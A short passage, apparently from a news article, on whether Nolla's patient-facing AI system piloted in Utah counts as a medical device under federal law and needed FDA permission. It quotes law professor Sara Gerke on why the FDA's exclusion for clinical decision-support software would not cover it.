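Utah also cannot loosen federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The FDA's exclusion for decision-support software covers software that advises health professionals, so it would not apply to Nolla's system, which deals directly with patients.
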